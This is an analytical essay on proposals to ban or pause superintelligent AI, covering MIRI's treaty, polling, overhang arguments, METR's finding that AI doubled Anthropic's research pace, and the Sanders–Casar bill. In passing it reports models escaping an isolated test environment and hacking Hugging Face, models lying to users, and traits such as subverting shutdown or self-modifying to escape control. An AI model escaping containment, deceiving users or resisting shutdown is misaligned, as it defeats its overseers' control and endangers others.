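The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, new ways of manufacturing them, and ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites. Officials would classify each kind of research as controlled, meaning they monitor it, or banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their own plan, but say it is necessary because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, ordinary consumer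 computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models.

People could still legally use existing chatbots and do research on particular applications such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that most people wouldn't feel the effects: "It's just that ChatGPT wouldn't change quite so often." They are probably right about the first year, but over decades people would miss out on many improvements. The exceptions for medicine would help only to the extent that specialised systems can do what more capable general-purpose ones would have done.

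### What its authors concede

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI, cost industry and investors money, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. They consider this better than a race to superintelligence. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today," but that progress in AI could make it less effective. They first published this judgement in November 2025 and repeated it in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference.

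Their limits are older than that, since they are based on the training methods of mid-2025. If training methods improve threefold each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would achieve what took more than 4 × 10^24 in August 2025, which is roughly what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. That is a modest change, and the technical body could lower the limit.

A more serious problem is that the agreement controls training much more tightly than use, because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable of doing much towards building superintelligence themselves. It acknowledges that models able to automate a large part of AI research would require more invasive controls. Amodei's call in November 2026 for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement suggests that governments may not be able to rely on models' limited abilities for much longer.

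The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues think five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough to solve the problem of control. Some AI companies hope to shorten the work by having AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that more capable ones may not be safe enough to trust with it. Their argument is a reason not to promise an early end to the halt, but it does not show that the work would take decades.

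They also concede that the political will was missing in mid-2025, when neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. MIRI's *Summary* responds that support for a policy can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss. It suggests that America and China first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, then share information about their AI systems, and only later negotiate limits on training. The final agreement would permit sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. Having a draft ready could save time if governments changed their minds, but the possibility of a crisis isn't evidence that they will.

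### The cost in freedom

A ban of this kind would limit what people may own and what scientists may study. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a reply to critics on their book's website. "It does not bring us joy to say it," they write. They suggest letting each person own up to around eight H100s without monitoring, half the number in MIRI's agreement. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so few people would notice the limit. They think everyone will die if the limit is too high, whereas a limit that is too low will only make it hard for some people to pursue interesting projects, so they see no sense in looking for the largest data center that is still safe.

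Yudkowsky and Soares are not enthusiastic about regulation in general. They believe the US Food and Drug Administration kills more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by stopping bad ones, and they mock the licensing of hair stylists. Their argument for a low limit holds if setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. It will not persuade someone who thinks extinction very unlikely, because it rests almost entirely on how large the loss would be.

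Researchers also have more to lose than chip owners. According to MIRI, a well-funded university laboratory has about sixteen H100s, so many academic groups would come close to the limit. The research ban would affect even scientists who owned no chips. Governments might interview former AI researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. They note that American courts have never settled whether such secrecy is constitutional when private citizens produce the information.

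They respond to the worry that these powers could serve an authoritarian government by arguing that superintelligence would be worse. If someone did manage to control it, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power. But this comparison assumes that superintelligence is coming, and a government could abuse its new powers even if it were not. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

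Scher and colleagues share the critics' worry that monitoring would become more intrusive over time. They think monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable and possibly unworkable, and they want to restrict research so that such monitoring never becomes necessary. Whether a ban would remain tolerable therefore depends largely on whether governments can slow the spread of better training methods. If they can't, they will eventually have to choose between far more surveillance and giving up the ban.

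### What the public wants

Polls show strong support for caution, but support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that "Superhuman AI" means systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks." They also read that many researchers think it could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

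In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64 percent of respondents said that developers should never build superintelligence (30 percent) or should build it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Another 16 percent would let companies proceed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that, in a separate question, 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

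The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." This appears to count everyone except the 5 percent who chose development as quickly as possible, so it would include people with no clear view and roughly 11 percent who were content to leave the matter to normal business.

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 through opt-in online panels, with a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. It asked them to compare other policies with a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which was in effect a pause. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent. But when the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, 66 percent chose the standards and only 21 percent chose the ban (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

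In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Respondents tend to agree with statements put to them in this form, so the true figure may be lower. Still, many of these voters must have preferred standards to a ban. The two views are consistent if they believe that standards would ensure control, and the survey described the standards as including guardrails to stop AI from evading control.

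Supporters of a ban say that nobody knows how to write such standards for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that neither regulators nor companies know how to make it safe. If they are right, the option that most voters chose is not available for superintelligence, and a requirement to demonstrate control would work as a ban until someone could meet it. Neither poll asked about a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, inspectors in data centers, or a ban on research, so the polls don't measure support for MIRI's agreement.

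## The argument for meeting powerful AI early

Some people who worry about superintelligence think that delaying it could increase the danger, while supporters of a ban, who share the worry, count each year without it as a year gained. Those who favor building it sooner think this would let the world meet powerful AI in stages and learn from each one, while holding back may mean that it arrives suddenly. OpenAI made this idea part of its strategy.

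Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set it out in February 2023 in an essay called *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Altman separated how soon AGI arrives (timelines) from how fast much more powerful systems follow it (takeoff). This gives four possible futures:

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
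|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | AGI comes soon, and much more powerful systems follow over years | AGI comes soon, and much more powerful systems follow almost at once |
| **Long timelines** | AGI comes late, and much more powerful systems follow over years | AGI comes late, and much more powerful systems follow almost at once |

Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff "the safest quadrant." He expected an early AGI to come with less compute overhang, which is existing computing power that nobody has yet used for training. He also thought developers could coordinate more easily if AGI came soon. A slow takeoff would leave more time to learn from real systems how to make them safe and adapt to them.

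Only the points about overhang and coordination are reasons to want AGI soon, since the point about learning is a reason to want a slow takeoff whenever it happens. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defended Altman's position more fully later in 2023. Its two writers did not work at OpenAI and were not fully convinced, but they tried to make the case as Altman would. They concede that a late AGI with a slow takeoff would be better still, because people would have just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. Their case for starting early is that a slow takeoff is less likely if AGI comes late.

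### How a pause could cause a jump

Suppose the largest training runs normally grow fivefold each year, and a law stops them for two years while factories keep making chips and developers keep buying them. When the law ends, the first new run can be 5 × 5 = 25 times as large as the last one before the pause.

Suppose also that researchers keep improving their methods during the pause, so that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Two years of this would multiply effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better methods, by another 3 × 3 = 9. The first run after the pause would then have 25 × 9 = 225 times the effective compute of the last one before it.

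AI would have been just as powerful after the same two years without the pause. But the pause removes the models in between, so someone who might have noticed a dangerous new ability at 20 times the old effective compute would first encounter it at 225 times.

The size of the jump depends on what the law covers:

| What stops for two years | Effective compute of the first run afterwards |
|---|---|
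| Large training runs | 225 times the last run before the pause |
| Large training runs and research into better methods | 25 times |
| Large training runs and chip production | 9 times |
| All of these | About the same as before |

Even the top row is probably too high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 11-fold over two years. Training runs can grow faster than that only if developers devote a rising share of their chips to them. Research would probably slow down too. The paper also cites an estimate that methods for pretraining have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If researchers could experiment only with small runs, two years of research might improve methods 2.25-fold. The jump would then still be large,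 at about 25-fold instead of 225-fold.

A company that can't sell better models may also buy fewer chips. But even a ban that covered everything would leave some room for a jump. Final training runs use only a small part of a developer's research computing, so the developer could put far more of its existing chips into a single run, though it could also do that without a pause.

MIRI's proposed agreement would restrict research into training methods and more efficient chips, which would remove much of the problem. It would track new chips but let factories keep making them, so hardware could still build up. If the ban ends as planned, a government could deal with this by raising the limit on training in steps. If the ban collapses or a court strikes it down, developers can use everything they have accumulated at once.

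AI Impacts, a research group, looked for overhang in other technologies in 2023 and found no clear example. This is only weak evidence against a jump following a pause, because AI may be unusual in depending so heavily on something people can stockpile while the technology itself does not advance.

An early AGI could also come with its own large overhang. If a company built AGI while developers were still spending far less than they could afford, investors and governments would have strong reason to pay for a much bigger run straight away. Altman's argument works best if AGI arrives when developers are already using nearly all the chips they can get. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* concludes that a leading company might do well to use up spare computing power now, even if that brings AGI closer, so that less is left for a sudden jump later.

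In early 2024, Altman was raising money to expand AI chip production, and critics asked why anyone worried about overhang would want more chips. Chips may not create an overhang if developers use them as soon as they arrive. But a larger supply would also let companies run more copies of a new AGI and train its successors sooner, which is hard to reconcile with wanting a slow takeoff. The plans are a good reason to doubt how far the argument guided OpenAI's decisions, though the argument could still be correct.

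### Who would have to coordinate

The claim about coordination was easier to accept in 2023. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* points out that there were only a handful of frontier developers then, all of them Western, and that most said they took the risks seriously. Training also needed so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. The essay predicted that this would change as commercial incentives grew, costs fell and Chinese companies caught up.

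They were largely right. Chinese companies such as Moonshot now come close to the American leaders. But if coordination was easiest in 2023, so was agreeing on a limit, and the same facts support an early treaty at least as well as early AGI. Building quickly can also make coordination harder, since a successful product attracts competitors who might otherwise have stayed out.

Recent events offer the argument some support. In 2026, AI agents were responsible for several serious hacking incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes Amodei's call for a slowdown, which the heads of rival companies backed, as a response to these incidents. This is roughly what the early-AGI argument predicts, because real systems showed a danger and the leading developers began discussing a joint slowdown. However, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,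 joined Trump in rejecting the idea, and companies that publicly support a slowdown may not slow down.

Amodei also believes that a responsible company at the frontier can improve the others. In his second essay on pacing, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join it. He claims that once a few recruits have done this, those companies become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but replies that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead makes its rivals race too, and that Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

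### Learning from real systems

OpenAI calls its approach to releases iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models in small steps so that people and institutions can react to each before the next arrives. Holding a model back might only delay the change until someone else releases a similar model, and the change would then be bigger. Developers also learn from a release how their models fail outside the laboratory, and legislators get something concrete to respond to.

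*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. During takeoff, safety researchers could run experiments on very powerful systems instead of guessing how they might behave. Governments tend to regulate in response to events, so they would get more done once powerful AI was in use. Ordinary people would have more chances to learn what AI is good for and how to protect themselves from it.

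The hope that AI will do much of the safety research also depends on gradual progress. Each generation would help make the next one safe, with GPT-5 helping to align GPT-6, for example. This only works if checking safety research is much easier than doing it, and if an AI can do the research without having dangerous abilities itself. Progress also has to come in small steps, so that a trusted assistant is never far behind the system it is meant to make safe. Even then, it is unclear how people would check the work of an assistant that understood the subject better than they did.

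Even if time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, we still need to know how much of it a pause would use up. One reader who commented on the essay guessed that a six-month pause would shorten the later takeoff by three months, assuming that better chips and better methods contribute about equally to progress and that only the chips would improve during the pause. In that case, the pause is worthwhile unless a month of takeoff is worth more than two months beforehand. Another reader thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research. At that rate, a six-month pause would be worthwhile only if it shortened takeoff by less than about 18 days.

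Nobody has measured how much a pause would shorten takeoff, or how much more a month of takeoff is worth than a month beforehand. A pause that stopped chip production as well as research might hardly shorten takeoff, in which case it would be worthwhile even if a month of takeoff were worth ten months beforehand. The comparison also leaves out anything else a pause might achieve, such as giving governments time to negotiate, and whether people would use the extra time well.

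### Early doesn't mean gradual

A company can try to build AGI sooner, but it has far less control over how fast takeoff happens afterward. Another commenter on the essay objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. He imagined two worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and safety is very hard, so speeding up lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In the other, overhang matters and safety is merely tricky, and speeding up raises the chance of survival from 5 to 50 percent.

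If both worlds are equally likely, speeding up gives an average survival chance of 25 percent and holding back gives 3 percent, so the commenter preferred speeding up. But these numbers are invented, and the answer depends almost entirely on the guess that holding back would give humanity a 5 percent chance in the second world. If that chance were above 49 percent, holding back would be the better choice. People who accept the reasoning can still disagree about what to do if they estimate that chance differently.

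The best evidence on whether takeoff will be slow comes from Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They saw scores for unreleased models and figures on training, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

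Anthropic combines its models' results on many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

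People still direct that research. Employees who used the strongest internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Progress only doubled, so they may be overestimating, or other parts of the work may be slowing them down. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had earlier estimated that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, based on Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. His estimate assumes that each line of new code is as useful as a line of the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

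There are good reasons for caution about METR's findings. They cover one company and mainly concern tasks whose results are easy to check. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too.

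Progress had already sped up more widely for another reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new method can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research.

METR did not find a sudden jump, but at twice the old pace, people have half as long to respond to each improvement. Overhang does not seem to have caused the acceleration, which is a problem for the argument that an early start makes takeoff slower. Developers trained larger models as the chips arrived, much as the argument recommends, yet progress at Anthropic accelerated because its models became useful for research. Still, researchers could measure the acceleration only because the models existed, and defenders of building early can fairly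 count that as learning from real systems.

The findings are worse for iterative deployment. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models more capable than any it had released, and it was using such models to develop their successors. A developer may have good reasons to keep a dangerous model private, but people outside the company can't adapt to a model they have never seen. If the company eventually releases its best model, they may meet several generations of improvement at once.

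### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

If better AI speeds up research, and the research produces still better AI, progress could keep accelerating even if a company hired nobody and bought no more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They distinguish it from fully automating AI research, which would not be enough to sustain acceleration if each new idea were much harder to find than the last.

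Their test multiplies three quantities:

return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to better methods > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which methods improve when research effort grows by 1 percent. The other two quantities are the percentage by which research effort grows when AI improves by 1 percent, and the percentage by which AI improves when methods improve by 1 percent. With made-up values of 1.2, 0.5 and 1, the product is 0.6, and progress would gradually slow unless the company kept adding researchers or chips. If the product is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster.

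Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents became available. They call this calculation rough and think the gain has been rising recently.

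Even if the product is above 1, it might not stay there. Suppose training has two necessary parts, each using 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's computing to a tenth would reduce the total from 100 units to 55. Eliminating it entirely would reduce the total only to 50, so progress would stall until AI could improve the other part too. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. A shortage of good data, or of computing power for experiments, could also end one.

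METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind several times during the investigation and is not confident about this. Its finding is consistent with the September calculation. Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues asked what would happen if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing, while METR measured progress at a company that was still adding computing power. AI can double the pace of research there and still be unable to sustain the acceleration on its own. However, the 9 percent estimate predates METR's assessment, and an estimate that included Anthropic's latest internal models might be higher.

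Some observers expect the gap to close soon. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If well-informed people were that wrong about the present, we shouldn't put much trust in forecasts of either a gradual takeoff or an explosion.

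A ban that limited chips would slow progress if AI research were below the threshold, even if companies kept using AI for research. If research were above the threshold, progress could keep accelerating for some time on the chips companies already had, so a government would have to restrict the research as well.

Building early is also safe only if developers can tell when they have reached a dangerous stage. Anthropic has set a warning line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its AI development much more closely. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says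 it is plausible that they had already crossed the line.

In his 2023 essay, Altman wrote that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments, and that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing used for new models. The fuller defence likewise assumes that leading companies would slow down once tests revealed a dangerous ability. Someone who accepts this argument can therefore oppose a ban in 2023 and support a pause in 2026. Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, and in October Anthropic was still improving its models at about twice the earlier rate.

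## Can a law define what it forbids?

Legislators who want to stop companies such as Anthropic from developing AI further must define what nobody may build. The most ambitious American attempt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence when he announced the bill three weeks earlier.

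### What the bill would prohibit

The bill has three targets and identifies each in a different way:

| Target | How the bill identifies it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | It exceeds human cognitive ability, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | A permanent ban |
| Systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" | They show any one of six listed traits that "could lead to" superintelligence | A ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying them, even inside a company |
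| Other advanced AI | It meets technical requirements, apparently including a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute | A pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules, then federal approval before each release |

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, gives the bill's definition of superintelligence. Del Schlangen quotes the bill's clause on precursors in the libertarian magazine Reason. The first precursor trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

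Companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced model. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or shut down. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could individuals acting without a company. The sponsors compare this with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter.

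Sanders and Casar first described a wider definition. Their one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their announcement of 23 September, preserved in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The difference is large, because today's best chatbots arguably already match most people at a broad range of tasks.

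The newer wording still does not specify which humans the system has to outperform. An average adult is a much lower standard than the best specialist in each field. Bryson Gillette's pollsters avoided this problem by asking about systems that significantly exceed the best human performance.

In another respect, the bill became stricter. The one-page summary did not list precursor traits, although a press release from the same day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, mentioned "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". The introduced bill bans any system with even one precursor trait, however far the system is from superintelligence.

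### Defining AI by what it might cause

The clause about destroying or disempowering humanity defines a system by the outcome it could cause. A corporate lawyer criticised this approach in 2025, in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. The lawyer argues that if a law bans whatever leads to human extinction, nobody can show that a developer has broken it until extinction has occurred, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

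This objection to the bill is too strong, because legislatures punish people for creating risks as well as for causing harm. Drunk driving is a crime even if the driver gets home safely. But a court trying a drunk driver has a breath test and decades of accident statistics. No developer can test whether a model could overthrow humanity, so before training a model, a developer could only guess whether the law would forbid it. At a trial, the jury would have to choose between expert witnesses who disagreed about something that had never happened.

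A defendant could also argue that the clause is too vague for a criminal law. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury", mainly because judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime instead of looking at what the defendant had done. The Court did not object to laws that apply a standard of risk to real conduct. This helps the bill, since prosecutors would have a real system to show the jury, but the jury would still have to imagine what that system could do to the world.

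### Defining AI by what it can do

The precursor traits are abilities, which testers can at least look for, but only once the model exists. As MIRI's researchers concede, nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so a developer could commit the crime and find out afterwards. Test results also depend on the tools and instructions that testers give the model, and users sometimes discover an ability months after release. A court would probably hear from one laboratory that had found the ability and another that had not.

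Congress could reduce such disputes by naming a test and a cutoff score. Developers would then have a reason to train models that scored just below the cutoff while keeping most of the ability. The lawyer expects companies to do this and compares it with legal tax avoidance, which can defeat the purpose of a tax law without breaking it.

The lawyer nevertheless wants a ban defined by abilities, as long as the thresholds are precise, and gives autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception as examples. The model is nuclear arms control, with its figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The comparison is a little loose, because nuclear inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures to judge how much missing material would matter, and no treaty makes 7 kilograms of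 plutonium acceptable. Still, inspectors can weigh or measure all of these quantities, but they have no similar way to measure "deceive humans", which, read literally, would cover a program that bluffs well at poker.

### Defining AI by computing power

Computing power is the only one of the three that a developer knows in advance, because the number of operations can be calculated from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. On Denain and Wu's figures, 10,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about one to two and a half months and cost $12 million to $56 million. A court could check the developer's account against purchase records, electricity bills and data center logs. Lawyers could still argue about whether to count the computing used to create training data, or whether to treat several short runs as one long one.

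The weakness is that the number measures a project's size, not its danger. One reader who replied to the lawyer gave reasoning models as an example. Within about four months of OpenAI's first preview of one, the reader wrote, university researchers could add similar reasoning to an existing model for less than $5,000. A threshold for large training runs would miss such work unless the law separately limited further training of existing models, as MIRI's proposal does. Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve.

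Computing limits are easy to measure, which is a serious advantage in a criminal law, although the lawyer dismisses them as a blunt proxy that officials choose for that reason. The bill's pause could sensibly use computing power to determine which developers had to stop and submit their plans, and officials would then assess a model's abilities before approving it. Developers would know their obligations beforehand, and a wrong guess about a model's abilities would lead to a refusal instead of a prosecution. The ban on precursor traits does not give developers this protection.

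A vague definition does less harm when the legal consequences of meeting it are lighter. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Energy Department set up a program to evaluate advanced AI. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the program would have to assess systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains, work alone for long periods and might modify themselves to escape control. This definition is about as vague as Sanders and Casar's, but a developer whose model met it would face an assessment rather than a prison sentence.

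### Whether the bill would outlaw existing models

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that, by the sponsors' own account, current models already have the forbidden traits. In their announcement, Sanders and Casar wrote that models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether the doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR estimated counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill doesn't qualify "automate", so a model that automates any of the work might be illegal.

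Other evidence supports him. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, and MeriTalk lists similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Developers have also not managed to stop their models from lying to users. If a court read the traits literally, every leading model would probably have at least one.

The ban includes possession, so the problem would extend beyond the companies. If Kimi K3 has one of the traits, a university or hobbyist with a copy on their own servers would be breaking the law, though prosecutors would have to prove recklessness to send anyone to prison. MIRI's agreement, which is far stricter about new training, would let both keep the model.

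Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he told reporters he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But when he introduced the bill, he said it would "immediately halt" certain abilities, including AI developing new AI in place of humans, so he evidently wants to stop some of what companies are doing now. The department would also supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company could sometimes repair a model instead of destroying it.

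Schlangen is right about the wording, which is a serious fault in a law that can send people to prison. Congress could correct it by requiring traits on the list to reach a stated degree, such as help with weapons that goes well beyond what a search engine provides, and by exempting copies of models released before a certain date. Those changes would make the law narrower than its sponsors may want, but closer to the ban on future systems described in its title.

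Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means knowing of a substantial risk and ignoring it. The lawyer wants to go further and make developers liable whatever they knew or intended, because companies treat fines as a business expense. That might work for fines or for closing a company, but for a long prison sentence it would run into *Staples v. United States* (1994), in which the Supreme Court required proof that a gun owner knew about the features that made his rifle an illegal machine gun. Recklessness is a reasonable compromise, although it gives developers a reason not to look too hard for forbidden traits. Mandatory testing by the department would help with that.

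### Whether to wait for a better definition

Several readers disagreed with the lawyer about how much precision a ban needs. One argued that lawmakers should start with a deliberately overbroad definition and narrow it as researchers learn where the danger lies, because waiting for a precise one would leave less time to act and could give the industry's lobby time to become more powerful. Another pointed out that many proposals, including Yudkowsky and Soares's, already rely on limits on chips or training compute. The lawyer conceded that the original claim had been too broad and said it applied mostly to campaigners, who often talk about preventing extinction without naming a threshold.

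A third reader cited the American ban on assault weapons as a warning about precise lists. That law named models and features, such as magazines holding more than ten rounds. The reader thought many of the listed features were cosmetic, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The reader would prefer the leaders of the United States and China to publish a list of forbidden activities and add that any other route to superintelligence is also forbidden.

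The lawyer replied that this is how a ban would fail, because once the text is signed, company lawyers have the job of finding a way around it. People who helped draft Europe's voluntary code for general-purpose AI had said it became weaker after each round of comments from the big laboratories.

Both have a point, one about international agreements and the other about criminal law. Two governments that want an agreement to work can settle a dispute over a catch-all clause by talking to each other. An engineer who could face 20 years in prison is entitled to know before acting what the crime is. A statute can partly solve this by letting officials update thresholds, as MIRI's agreement does with its technical body, and by punishing people only for what they do after the new threshold is published.

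### Publishing code and weights as free speech

In the United States, a ban on distributing models would also face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedents come from the government's attempt to control encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued over a rule that required a licence to put it online. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that source code could be protected expression and that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained it. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

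The government can sometimes restrict code even when it is protected as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech but found that the order targeted what the program did. Such a restriction can survive if it serves a substantial public interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used a similar standard in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) when it upheld a law forcing the sale of TikTok on national security grounds.

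None of these cases was about model weights. Programmers write source code and other programmers read it, but weights are produced by software, and nobody can read ideas from them. That makes weights look more like a machine than an essay, so a ban on publishing them would have a better chance in court than the rules Bernstein challenged. A computing threshold would be easier to defend than some of the precursor traits, because it doesn't depend on what a model communicates. If the government banned a model because it can explain how to design a weapon, the developer could argue that the law targets the information, and courts are much more suspicious of laws that do that.

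A ban on publishing research would be the hardest to defend. In 1979, a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. MIRI's plan has this problem because it would prohibit papers on better training methods, while the Sanders–Casar bill mostly avoids it by targeting systems.

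### A narrower ban on self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a smaller bill. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. In an interview released five days later, he proposed a "skinny bill" that would not let RSI continue unchecked until people had better control of the situation. He thought some Republicans might support the bill.

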